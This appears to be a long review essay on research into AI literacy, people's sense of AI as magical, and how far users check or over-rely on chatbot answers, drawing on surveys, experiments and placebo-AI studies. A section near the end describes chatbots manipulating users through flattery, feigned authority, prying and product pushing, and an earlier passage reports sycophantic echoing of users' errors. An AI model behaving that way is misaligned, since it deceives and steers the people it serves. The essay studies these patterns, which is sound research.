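In Study 4, Tully and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with seven statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In Study 5 they used six of these statements and added four about awe, including one about getting goosebumps. People with lower test scores found AI more magical in both studies, and reported more awe in Study 5.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which divides a link between two things into a part that runs through a third thing and a part that doesn't. In Study 4, the part that runs through magic is found by multiplying how much less magical people find AI for each extra right answer on the test (0.09 points) by how much more receptive they are for each extra point of magic, among people with the same test score. If the second number were 0.2, for example, the result would be 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.018.

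Tully and colleagues estimated that in Study 4, seeing AI as magical statistically accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 of the total link of 0.10 between knowing less about AI and being more willing to use it. That is roughly a tenth to three-tenths of the link, so most of it had some other source. In Study 5, seeing AI as magical and feeling awe accounted for between 0.02 and 0.05, about as much as the whole link of 0.04.

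These figures are correlations between survey answers, and several explanations fit them. People may want AI because it seems magical, or people who already enjoy using AI may come to describe it as magical. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement they read, which would raise their scores for magic, awe and receptivity together. A mediation analysis can't show which explanation is right, because the researcher assumes the order of causes before running it.

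In *Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving*, Liu, Zhang and Pan (2026) used their data on engineering students to test a model in which AI literacy led to more checking, which led to better work. They found an indirect link, but they also found one when they swapped checking and work, so they declined to treat the first model as evidence of cause.

To show that seeing AI as magical makes people more willing to use it, an experimenter would have to make it seem more magical to a randomly chosen group and see whether their willingness increased. Tully and colleagues tried this in a supplementary study, reported in an appendix. They asked 1,032 Americans to consider AI-generated music, describing it to some as "enchanting and magical" and to others as practical and efficient. They then asked how likely people were to use AI to write a song for a friend's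 birthday.

The magical description made almost no difference, raising the average by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.27), so a large effect is unlikely. The correlation between literacy and receptivity was −0.12 among people who read the magical version and −0.06 among the rest. Tully and colleagues call this directional evidence for their theory, but a gap that small could easily be chance. A paragraph of sales copy may be too weak to make AI seem magical, and they do not report checking whether it did. Still, this was their only experiment that varied how magical AI sounded, and it didn't support their explanation.

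### An aura of magic

The abstract of the accepted manuscript, which the blog Marginal Revolution quoted in January 2025, ended by suggesting to companies that "maintaining an aura of magic around AI could be beneficial for adoption". The published abstract omits this and ends with the milder point that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal.

The advice is still in the body of the published article, where Tully and colleagues write that marketing aimed at people with low AI literacy "may benefit from promoting an aura of magic around AI". They add that companies should not exploit these consumers and should design products with their welfare in mind. In the interview with The Capitol Forum, Longoni called the research "purely descriptive" and said some readers had taken it as more prescriptive than the researchers intended. Longoni also thought a predatory company might frighten off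 the people it hoped to attract, because those who know less about AI are also more afraid of it. The supplementary experiment gives companies a simpler reason to doubt the advice, since its magical sales pitch did not make people any keener.

### Less capable, more frightening and still wanted

Study 5 complicates the theory. People with low AI literacy rated AI as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or piloting a plane than people with higher literacy did. They also had more fears about AI, such as that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete, yet they showed more interest in AI products. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for fear and perceived capability, the link between low literacy and receptivity became stronger.

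Two follow-ups to Study 6 had similar results. One, with 203 people, found no significant relationship between AI literacy and how capable people thought AI was. The other, with 202, found that people with lower AI literacy considered it less ethical to use AI for the tasks.

People who doubt that AI can do a job have more reason to check its work, so these findings don't fit the picture of a naive user who accepts an AI's answers because it seems infallible. Their willingness to use AI is weak evidence of how they would treat its answers. People with low AI literacy also reported both more awe and more fear on average, which doesn't fit neatly into Seibel and Maier's model, where awe and a sense of threat have opposite effects on users. However, the awed and the fearful may have been partly different people.

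### Tasks that don't seem to need a human

In Study 6, the gap between people with low and high literacy shrank for tasks that seemed to depend on objective data. Study 7 tested this more directly. Some participants rated ten tasks that seem to need distinctly human traits, such as writing an opinionated editorial, designing a monument or counselling people at the end of life. The others rated ten tasks from the same fields that seem to need only traits humans share with AI, such as checking a news outlet's sources, drawing blueprints or analysing medical test results.

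For each extra correct answer on the literacy test, participants were on average 0.12 points less receptive to AI for the humanlike tasks and 0.08 points more receptive for the others. Tully and colleagues had predicted that the link would depend on the task, because a program that calculates how much fabric a factory needs is unlikely to awe many people. But they did not measure whether participants in this study saw AI as magical, and people who know more about AI may simply prefer it for the work they think it does well. Participants were also 1.17 points less receptive to AI for the humanlike tasks overall, so those with low literacy may not have been keen to use it for them, only less reluctant than others.

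The reversal matters for overreliance because a medical report can contain factual errors, unlike an abstract painting. For tasks like the medical report, people who knew *more* about AI were more willing to use it. If willingness led to careless use, Study 7 would suggest that knowledgeable people are at greater risk on tasks where errors are easiest to define.

### Image generators are not chatbots

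Study 3 was the only one of the seven in which Tully and colleagues asked people how often they had used AI. The 401 participants reported their use of image generators, productivity tools, website-design services, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT over a six-month period, and the researchers averaged the five answers.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the public data and objected to this average. About two-thirds of participants had used a writing assistant at least once, but between 65% and 78% had never used each of the other four tools. The answers about those four therefore mainly show who had tried them, not how much people used them.

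Inouzhe Valdes reproduced the overall link, then analyzed writing assistants separately from the four non-text tools. The main method was ordered logit, which suits ranked answers that are not evenly spaced, such as "once or twice" and "on a weekly basis". A negative coefficient means that people with higher literacy used the tools less. The coefficient was −0.377 for the non-text tools, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, and −0.090 for writing assistants, which was not statistically significant (p = .387).

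The model's predicted chance of never having used a non-text tool rose from 50% for people two standard deviations below average in AI literacy to 82% for people two above. The chance of never having used a writing assistant rose only from 27% to 35% between the same groups.

The result for writing assistants depends on which variables the analysis controls for. The figures above adjust for age, income, general knowledge, desire for autonomy and gender. Tully and colleagues left out age and income but included readiness to adopt new technology. With their controls, the coefficient for writing assistants became −0.290 and statistically significant (p = .010), and the one for non-text tools became more negative, at −0.502.

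Technology readiness probably explains much of the change. People with higher AI literacy were also readier to adopt technology, and readier people used AI more, which partly hid the negative link between literacy and use. A company that wants to know who uses its chatbot has little reason to adjust for technology readiness, but a researcher who wants to isolate the role of knowledge might.

In the reanalysis, the evidence for a link between literacy and use is weakest for writing assistants, the tools in the survey most likely to give people factual claims that need checking. This doesn't prove that literacy is unrelated to chatbot use. Inouzhe Valdes does not draw that conclusion, and did not formally test whether the coefficients for text and non-text tools differ.

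Careless answers could also produce some of this pattern. A person who clicks at random will get about 4 of the 17 literacy questions right and average 3 on the five-point scale of use, far above the typical honest answer of "Never". A few such people would make low literacy seem linked to high use, especially for tools that hardly anyone had tried. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, and in Study 2 the result stayed significant when they excluded the 42% of students who had failed one. The data are public, so anyone could test whether the link in Study 3 holds without the people who scored no better than chance.

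### What Study 2 could have shown about checking

None of the seven studies observed anyone checking an AI's answer. Study 2 came closest. Tully and colleagues showed students a page written by ChatGPT and asked how they would use such a program for four assignments: an opinion piece, a history report, a poem and a story. Students chose from five answers:

1. They would not use it.
2. They would use it for ideas but write the assignment themselves.
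3. They would have it write a first draft and then rewrite it.
4. They would have it complete the assignment, then fact-check it and fix any errors.
5. They would have it complete the assignment and submit it as written.

The last two answer options differ only in scrutiny, but Tully and colleagues averaged each student's answers for the four assignments, which hid that difference. A student who would rewrite every draft gets an average of 3, as does one who would refuse to use AI for two assignments and submit the other two unchecked. In the average, giving up fact-checking (moving from 4 to 5) also counts as much as asking for ideas (moving from 1 to 2).

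Tully and colleagues separated the students who would use AI from those who would not, and found that students with lower AI literacy were more likely to be willing to use it. They could also have taken the students who would let AI complete an assignment and compared, by literacy, how many would fact-check the result. That would still have measured only intentions, and an assignment such as a poem about falling in love in Venice contains few facts to check.

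Other studies have similar gaps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. Several measured only reliance, including one on solving mazes and one that used questions from a law-school admission test.

### Do people who know more about AI check it more?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a chatbot that answered about half of them wrongly. They used a browser extension to log the other pages people opened while answering. Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was largely a matter of personal habit, as 82 people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did.

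People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI were not significantly more likely to check the chatbot's answers, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to. But when the chatbot was wrong, people with higher self-rated literacy found the right answer more often, even after adjusting for how many pages they opened. They may have been better at judging when to disbelieve the chatbot, or at using what they found.

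The study probably understates how many people never check. Participants knew that the extension was recording them, and every page had a button for searching the web. Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. This was a sensible way to remove people who made no effort, but it may also have removed people who treat chatbots that way in everyday life.

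Self-rated familiarity is also a poor measure of what people know about AI. Liu and colleagues gave 1,206 mechanical engineering students at three Chinese universities a 12-question test about using AI in engineering. The students' scores correlated only weakly (0.265) with their ratings of their own AI literacy.

Students who did better on the test reported checking AI output more often (a correlation of 0.398). They were also better at finding faults in two flawed AI answers (0.404), one of which recommended an aluminium alloy for a welded bracket on the coast only because it was strong. Students' ratings of their own literacy barely correlated with how well they found the faults (0.095).

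This is better evidence that people who know more about AI scrutinize it more, but it has weaknesses. Some of the test questions were about checking, such as what to do with citations that nobody can verify, so part of the link comes from overlap between the two measures. The students reported their own checking, and because they took the test unsupervised, some may have used AI to answer it. The two engineering tasks also told students to look for errors, which measures how well they can check rather than whether they usually do.

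Liu and colleagues also found that students who used AI on more days each week reported checking its output more often, even among students with the same test score. This is a reason not to treat receptivity as a lack of scrutiny.

Evidence is mixed on whether related kinds of knowledge make users more likely to scrutinize AI. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Alhur and Alnasser surveyed 487 adults who had asked AI about health, and those who were better at finding and judging health information online had stronger intentions to verify the answers. But Neuroscience News describes a study in which AI-literate people who used ChatGPT overestimated their own performance more than novices did, and overconfident users may see little need to check AI's answers.

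### Teaching people about AI

Tully and colleagues measured literacy but did not try to change it, so they can't show what would happen if people learned more. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran a randomised experiment with final-year high school students. Some students read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with the help of ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

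Reading the text made students more doubtful of the suggestions but no better at telling good ones from bad. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. Students who read it were also more likely to ignore correct suggestions, according to a summary from the University of Warwick.

A longer course with practical exercises had more success. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Some of them attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned why chatbots make mistakes and practised judging and improving the chatbots' answers. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Clerc and colleagues supplied a prompt for each problem, but half the prompts left out important information.

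When pupils used one of these incomplete prompts, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and got slightly higher marks. Pupils' descriptions of their own attitudes and habits did not reliably predict what they did.

The practice may explain why the workshop worked better than the text, but the two studies also differed in the pupils' ages, the tasks and the type of mistake. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes rather than individuals, so the classes may have differed to begin with. They also excluded 27 workshop pupils who missed the later session, and they did not test whether the improvement lasted beyond two days.

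Follow-up questions are also a limited form of checking, because the answers come from the same chatbot and may repeat a wrong answer the user has given it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied this problem in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Training in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice people got, because the chatbot copied their incorrect rankings less directly. But users' errors still spread into its replies, and where this happened, both the advice and the users' final performance were worse.

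## Do people check AI less when they believe it is powerful?

People who are keen to use AI may still check its answers, so researchers have to look at what people do after getting one. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with a chatbot they had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. Across three experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers.

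The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people go beyond their first thought. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Shaw and Nave used seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer.

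When participants asked the chatbot about a question, it randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. They could follow, argue with or ignore the chatbot before typing their own final answer.

### Four wrong answers in five accepted

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 had no chatbot, and the other 238 had one, which they opened on a little over half the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

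People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with one scored about 25 points higher (71.0%) on questions where it was set to be correct, and about 14 points lower (31.5%) where it was set to be wrong, though the paper's abstract gives the drop as 15 points. The averages for people with a chatbot include questions on which they never opened it, so the effect on those who did consult it was probably larger.

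The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though the chatbot was set to be wrong about half the time. People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every question, people were about as sure of their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

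### What a wrong answer reveals about checking

Shaw and Nave inferred cognitive surrender from people's final answers. Across all three experiments, they looked at every case where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2% of these cases, the person gave the chatbot's wrong answer, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, the person overrode the chatbot and got the question right, which they called cognitive offloading, their term for using a tool while continuing to think. In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong.

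But many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer by themselves. Someone who thinks about the bat-and-ball problem, settles on 10 cents and then finds that the chatbot agrees still counts as having surrendered. Suppose that people who consulted the chatbot would have got 46 out of 100 questions right on their own, and 54 wrong. With a faulty chatbot they got about 80 wrong, so it caused roughly 26 extra errors, far fewer than the 73 cases that count as surrender. Many people in the remaining surrender cases may also have accepted the answer without thinking, but we can't tell from their answers.

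Shaw and Nave therefore measured overreliance more directly than scrutiny. They also told online participants not to use outside help, so the main way to check an answer was to work through the puzzle. Still, chance alone decided who got a chatbot and when it was wrong, so the extra errors are good evidence that the chatbot displaced some people's own reasoning, leading them to accept wrong answers to puzzles they would have solved by themselves.

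AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know, which is often the sensible response to an answer they can't check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so it remains unclear whether an AI that is usually right would have the same effect. They also say future studies should measure verification directly.

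### Hurry, money and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per question. These participants opened the chatbot on 49.9% of questions, slightly less often than people with no time limit, who opened it on 53.9%. The two groups followed wrong advice about equally often, 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

The time limit made it harder to correct the chatbot. In the pooled data, people under time pressure overrode a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases. They more often rejected the chatbot's answer and still got the question wrong. Some may have run out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as incorrect.

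In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after every question whether they had got it right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

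Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so it is unclear which one helped. Payment gives people a reason to make an effort, and feedback shows them that the chatbot is often wrong. Separating their effects would have required one group with only payment and another with only feedback.

Even with payment and feedback, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers more than half the time. They got 64.2% of questions right without the chatbot, but only 45.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gap of about 19 points. For the other group, the gap was about 12 points (42.4% and 30.7%). Payment and feedback improved people's answers overall, but did not bring their scores with a wrong chatbot closer to their unaided scores. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

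### Who surrendered

Shaw and Nave found that trust in AI was the clearest predictor of surrender. When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had more than four times the odds of adopting its answer rather than correcting it. People with a greater need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking, were more likely to correct it, as were people who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

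These patterns are less consistent in the separate experiments. Need for cognition did not significantly predict whether people followed the chatbot in either of the first two experiments, and fluid intelligence predicted it only in the first. The result for trust has another weakness, because participants rated their trust in AI after answering the questions. Relying on a chatbot for half an hour and feeling confident about the results might have raised the trust they reported.

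Trust also differs from a sense of mystery. Shaw and Nave suggest that an AI's perceived authority probably affects how readily people surrender to its answers, but they did not measure whether participants thought the chatbot had powers that can't be explained. Their experiments show that many people accept wrong answers, but not whether a sense of mystery contributes.

### Effort, wording, track record and human manner

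Someone might accept a chatbot's answer for more ordinary reasons, such as avoiding the work of checking it. If this is the reason, people should check more when checking is easy or well rewarded, whatever they believe about the machine. The payment result fits this explanation, although the feedback makes that result harder to interpret. The time-limit result fits less well, because the limit made thinking harder but did not lead people to consult the chatbot more.

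People may also be responding to the wording of the answers. Shaw and Nave think people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative, and suggest that awkward or surprising answers could prompt more thought. If so, people would check a wrong answer more carefully when it is clumsily written, and a fluent, confident stranger would fool them as easily as a fluent, confident chatbot. These experiments can't test this idea because the chatbot always presented its wrong answers confidently.

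People may also be relying on a good track record. If so, they should check less as they see more correct answers, and more once they learn of errors. The feedback result fits this, but many participants still followed the chatbot after learning that it made mistakes. That could be reasonable for someone with long experience of reliable chatbots, since seven questions are too few to outweigh it, although a careful user might notice that the chatbot was unusually bad at these puzzles.

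The fourth explanation is that chatbots seem human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people attribute human qualities to things that aren't human. We know our own minds best, so we explain unfamiliar behaviour using familiar ideas such as beliefs and intentions. Some theorists think evolution made us too quick to do this, because overlooking a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush moving in the wind for one does little harm.

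Language makes the tendency stronger, because until recently almost anything that could hold a varied conversation was a person. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind humanlike text, much as people see faces in clouds. They think people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with the 1966 chatbot ELIZA but lasts with modern language models. Freire and colleagues reply that an impression isn't correct just because it lasts.

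If users defer to chatbots because they seem human, removing the first-person language and warmth should lead users to check more. The premise has some support. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which humanlike voices, first-person wording and empathy made an AI seem more accurate and less risky, although its factual quality had not changed. But people could still check an AI that seems accurate.

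Users may find a chatbot less mysterious when they see it as human-like, because thinking of it as a well-read friend gives them a familiar way to understand it. Human-likeness and mystery are still easy to confuse, since both involve crediting a program with more than calculation.

Mystery matters in its own right only if people check the same answer less when they believe it came from something more powerful, with effort, wording, track record and manner held constant. The experiments closest to this test use machines that do nothing useful, so any difference must come from what people believe.

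### The random mood meter

In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018), twelve people wrote about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a dial called the E-meter moved up and down. According to the web page, an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was, but the dial actually moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction, whenever they typed a word of more than four letters.

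Participants rated the meter's accuracy from 1 to 7, and the median was 5, or "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many people called it accurate as called it inaccurate. They were judging it on their own feelings, which they should have known better than anyone else.

The E-meter shows that people can believe in a machine that doesn't talk like a human. It had no voice, personality or fluent wording, and participants had no past experience with it. It also shows that people can believe in a machine while testing it. Many participants tried positive or negative words to see how the dial would respond. One noticed that it went up at "father" and again at "trust", and concluded that the program associated both words with good things.

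A dial that is equally likely to rise or fall has a one in four chance of passing a two-word test like this. If all twelve participants tried it, about three would see the meter pass by luck. Longer tests would have exposed it, since a random dial has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten words right, but few people would test a mood meter so thoroughly for fun. The participant who tried "father" and "trust" did find evidence that the meter was wrong.

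People also made excuses for the meter. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the meter could detect how they really felt, beyond what their words showed. One of these three thought their writing should have been rated close to neutral, but accepted the meter's more negative rating because the week had been hard. This is close to perceived mystery, because the participant credited the meter with knowledge it could not have got from the text. It also resembles the Zande habit of explaining away a failed oracle.

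The study is a small pilot with no control group. Four of the twelve participants were acquaintances of the researchers, and their comments were used to improve the system during the study. More importantly, nobody saw the same meter with a less impressive description, such as "a program that counts cheerful words". Without that comparison, we can't tell whether people believed the meter because it seemed intelligent or because they tend to believe any instrument a researcher gives them.

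### The hair-dryer brain scanner

Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014), in *Empirical neuroenchantment*, built a fake brain scanner from 1960s medical scrap and the dome of an old salon hair dryer. They meant it to look ridiculous, but told 58 students that it could read their minds. Each student thought of a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, wrote them down and hid the paper in a pocket. The experimenter secretly found out the answers with a magician's technique, and the computer displayed them after a "scan".

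Seventy-six percent of the students believed in the machine, meaning they rated its believability at 4 or more on a scale from 0 to 6. Twenty-six of the students were from an advanced course on the strengths and limits of brain imaging. Raz, who taught it, had repeatedly told them that such mind-reading was impossible and had tested them on this in the final exam. They also knew he had worked as a magician. About 65% of them still believed in the machine. The two percentages imply that about 84% of the other 32 students believed in it, so the course seems to have reduced belief, but not by much.

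The students had better evidence than the E-meter's users. There are 81,000 possible combinations of a two-digit and a three-digit number, so a machine that names both correctly, along with the colour and the country, has not done it by luck. The students were right that something remarkable was happening, but they credited the scanner when a trick was far more likely, particularly in a former magician's laboratory.

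This resembles Gell's account of how viewers attribute the carved canoe-board to magic. But Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the machine from ordinary deference to experts in a university laboratory. A third group that saw the same trick without a scanner would have helped separate these. The researchers also recorded what students believed, but not whether anyone looked under the dome or asked to repeat the test with a new number.

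### Imaginary help with word puzzles

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, that may still make patients feel better because they expect it to. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, applied the idea to software. Their first experiment recruited 369 people online to unscramble words, and they analysed the results of 255. They told everyone about three versions of the task and then which version they would get:

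- In the plain version, nothing adjusted the difficulty.
- In the traceable version, the system made puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers.
- In the opaque version, a neural network watched the participant through a webcam and set the difficulty from their heart rate and facial expressions, by a method that the researchers did not specify.

In fact everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order, with no help of any kind.

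There is no sign that mystery made a system more impressive. The webcam version was more inscrutable than the traceable one, but only people with the traceable version expected to do significantly better than people with the plain one. Expectations did not differ significantly between the traceable and webcam versions, though people rated the traceable one as more useful (14.8 against 12.2, on a scale from 4 to 28).

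Neither system affected how well people did. They solved 70.6% of the puzzles with no supposed help, 71.1% with the traceable system and 67.6% with the webcam. Afterwards, though, people who had used either system were more likely than those with the plain version to say that the puzzles had adapted to them. Kosch and colleagues conclude that participants do not check whether a system works.

That may be too harsh. Participants using the traceable system who checked whether an easier puzzle followed a mistake would often have found that it did, which would have supported the false story. People make most of their mistakes on hard puzzles, and a randomly drawn puzzle will probably be easier than an unusually hard one before it. To recognize that the story was false, participants would have needed to know what a random sequence looks like.

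In a second experiment, 75 people tried 40 puzzles with the plain version and 40 with the webcam version. They expected to solve 24.4 with the webcam's help and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 (61%) either way. After using both, they still thought they had done better with the webcam. So an opaque system can raise expectations too, at least when people compare it with having no help.

### Bad reviews that barely mattered

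Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower people's expectations instead. Participants saw a letter flash for a twentieth of a second and chose which of two letters it had been. The researchers attached electrodes to participants' fingers and said that an AI would use these to track their stress and adjust the pace of the task, though there was no AI. They told 31 people that the system was reliable and improved performance. They told the other 33 that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had made earlier users more stressed and less accurate.

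Both groups thought the AI would help, estimating on average 142 correct answers out of 200 with it on and 130 with it off. The description made no clear difference to these estimates. People also did very slightly better when the screen announced that the AI was active, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%.

Belief in the AI probably did not cause this small improvement. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system, and the difference in speed was similar whether or not people had believed in it. Some may have tried a little harder because they saw that something was supposedly monitoring them.

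Kloft and colleagues then gave the negative description to 90 people online. Half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The other half expected to get about 20 more answers right with the AI than without it, while those who had to understand the description expected almost no difference. They still thought the AI would make them somewhat faster, but part of what looked like stubborn faith in AI was careless reading. Similarly, users who ignore a chatbot's small warning that it can make mistakes may not have noticed it.

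### The "AI" mouse

Some companies sell computer mice as "AI-assisted" when all they have added is a button that opens a chatbot. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) tested how such claims affect users. Their 28 participants, mostly students in technical subjects, clicked on targets of different sizes at different distances. Everyone used the same ordinary HP mouse three times: once with no special description, once after being told that a machine learning model was predicting and smoothing the cursor's movements, and once after being told that a sensor on their other hand was helping an AI guide the cursor.

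Participants expected to do significantly better with the supposed AI. But it made no significant difference to their speed and accuracy, how hard they found the task or how usable they found the mouse. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one. Clicking also gives instant feedback, which may quickly correct inflated expectations. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) links placebo effects to settings where quality is subjective or hard to verify, which describes a chatbot's summary of a lawsuit better than it describes a mouse click.

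None of these placebo studies gave people an answer to accept or check. People did a task themselves while a fake system supposedly adjusted it. The studies are therefore good evidence that the word "AI" raises expectations, but very indirect evidence about scrutiny.

Von Felten and colleagues cite two more relevant findings. Leffrang and Mueller labelled a standard statistical model "AI", which changed how people saw it but not how far they followed its advice. Langer and colleagues found that people considered the same system more complex and competent when it was called "AI" instead of something like "computer", though in some uses the "AI" label made it seem less fair and less trustworthy.

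Belief sometimes affects behaviour. Kloft and colleagues describe an experiment by Villa and colleagues in which people with high hopes for a fake AI enhancement took more risks in their decisions. Taking more risks because of help that doesn't exist is somewhat like skipping a check, but a person could also take bold risks based on advice they had checked.

### Replies designed to steer

In the examples so far, the machines were wrong or useless. A chatbot can also steer its users, and people who scrutinize it should notice. Shi and colleagues call such behaviour a "dark pattern", a term designers coined for websites that trick people, for example by hiding the button to cancel a subscription. They include unintended behaviour because it is often unclear whether a language model's behaviour comes from a deliberate choice or from its training.

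In one study, 34 people saw eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply, and said what they noticed and preferred. They readily objected when a chatbot pretended to have authority, pried into private matters, pushed a product, or agreed with the user for no good reason. They often missed flattery, politeness and excessive length, which look like a chatbot's normal behaviour. They were more likely to miss these subtle methods when concentrating on a task, or when they relied on the AI and doubted their own judgement.

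That last detail is the most relevant to mystery. People who think a system knows better than they do have a reason to dismiss their own suspicions. But a person can also doubt their own judgement while thinking the chatbot is quite ordinary.

Most participants resisted replies they recognised as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of these replies because they were comforting, convenient or fun. Being better at detecting deception would not have changed much for this group.

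Luguri and Strahilevitz, cited by Shi and colleagues, found a similar difference on websites. Subtle tricks more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, while aggressive ones caused a backlash. Less educated people were more susceptible to the subtle tricks. If people respond to chatbots the same way, a chatbot with boastful claims of superhuman insight might attract more scrutiny than a modest, agreeable one.

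The scenarios probably made the manipulation easier to spot than it would be in real life, since participants saw a neutral reply for comparison and knew they were evaluating chatbots. They also read prepared conversations, so the study shows what people notice when they examine a chatbot's replies but provides little evidence about how often they do so.

### What people say about checking

People's own accounts of how they check AI are more reassuring. For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school in July 2025, for about ten minutes each. Many described checking as part of trust. They said they compared an AI's claims with other sources, looked for evidence they could identify, or relied on the AI less when they could not assess what it had written. One said they could have confidence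 in important information if it came with references to check.

On this account, trust and scrutiny are compatible, since people trust a source partly because they can check it. The interviewees valued explanations and sources because these helped them decide whether to believe a particular answer, and they did not describe awe at a system beyond explanation.

They also said they checked more when an error would matter. Several were relaxed about stories, drafts and everyday learning, but cautious about news and specialist knowledge. One used AI drafts for unimportant work and checked specialist answers against academic sources. Some felt broadly confident in AI for routine learning and mentioned no particular safeguards.

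Lai and colleagues then surveyed 934 people and found that trust in AI rose with self-reported AI literacy (a strong association of 0.69 in standardized units) and with how often people used AI. These results need careful interpretation because three of the ten trust questions ask whether people would trust AI more if it explained itself or gave its sources. A sceptic could strongly agree with all three. These questions form one of the scale's three parts, and people who scored higher on that part used AI less often after the researchers adjusted for the other two. A high overall score can therefore reflect both trust in AI and a desire for evidence.

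Self-reports are generally weak evidence here because almost everyone knows they are supposed to check. A student talking to a researcher at school has an obvious reason to sound careful. In the study by Clerc and colleagues, pupils' descriptions of their habits were also a poor guide to what they did.

The interview and experimental findings do agree that people check more when the stakes are higher. Lai's interviewees said they were more careful when mistakes had consequences. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode twice as many wrong answers when they had money and feedback to motivate them, though they still followed 58% of the wrong answers they saw. People may therefore be right about when they check more, even if they exaggerate how much they check.

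## Do explanations make people check more?

If mystery discourages people from checking AI, explaining how it works should help. Ethics guidelines and EU rules rely on explanations to help people oversee and challenge automated decisions. Hüholt (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, that much of this policy assumes people will read the explanations. But people might ignore an explanation, or find it so reassuring that they stop looking for mistakes.

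### Who opens an explanation?

Hüholt and three co-authors ran two online experiments, with 393 and 492 Americans. Each participant read about a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. In the moral version the car would hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and in the neutral version it would only damage property. Participants then saw what an AI had decided and could click to read a detailed explanation.

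In the first experiment, 88% of people clicked in the neutral version and 85% in the moral one. In the second, the figures were 85% and 86%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These figures probably overstate how often people would read explanations in everyday life. Everyone had to wait 90 seconds whether or not they clicked, so reading took no extra time and gave them something to do. Each person also saw only one unfamiliar scenario. Hüholt expects curiosity to fade when people see explanations routinely, as a loan officer might with every application.

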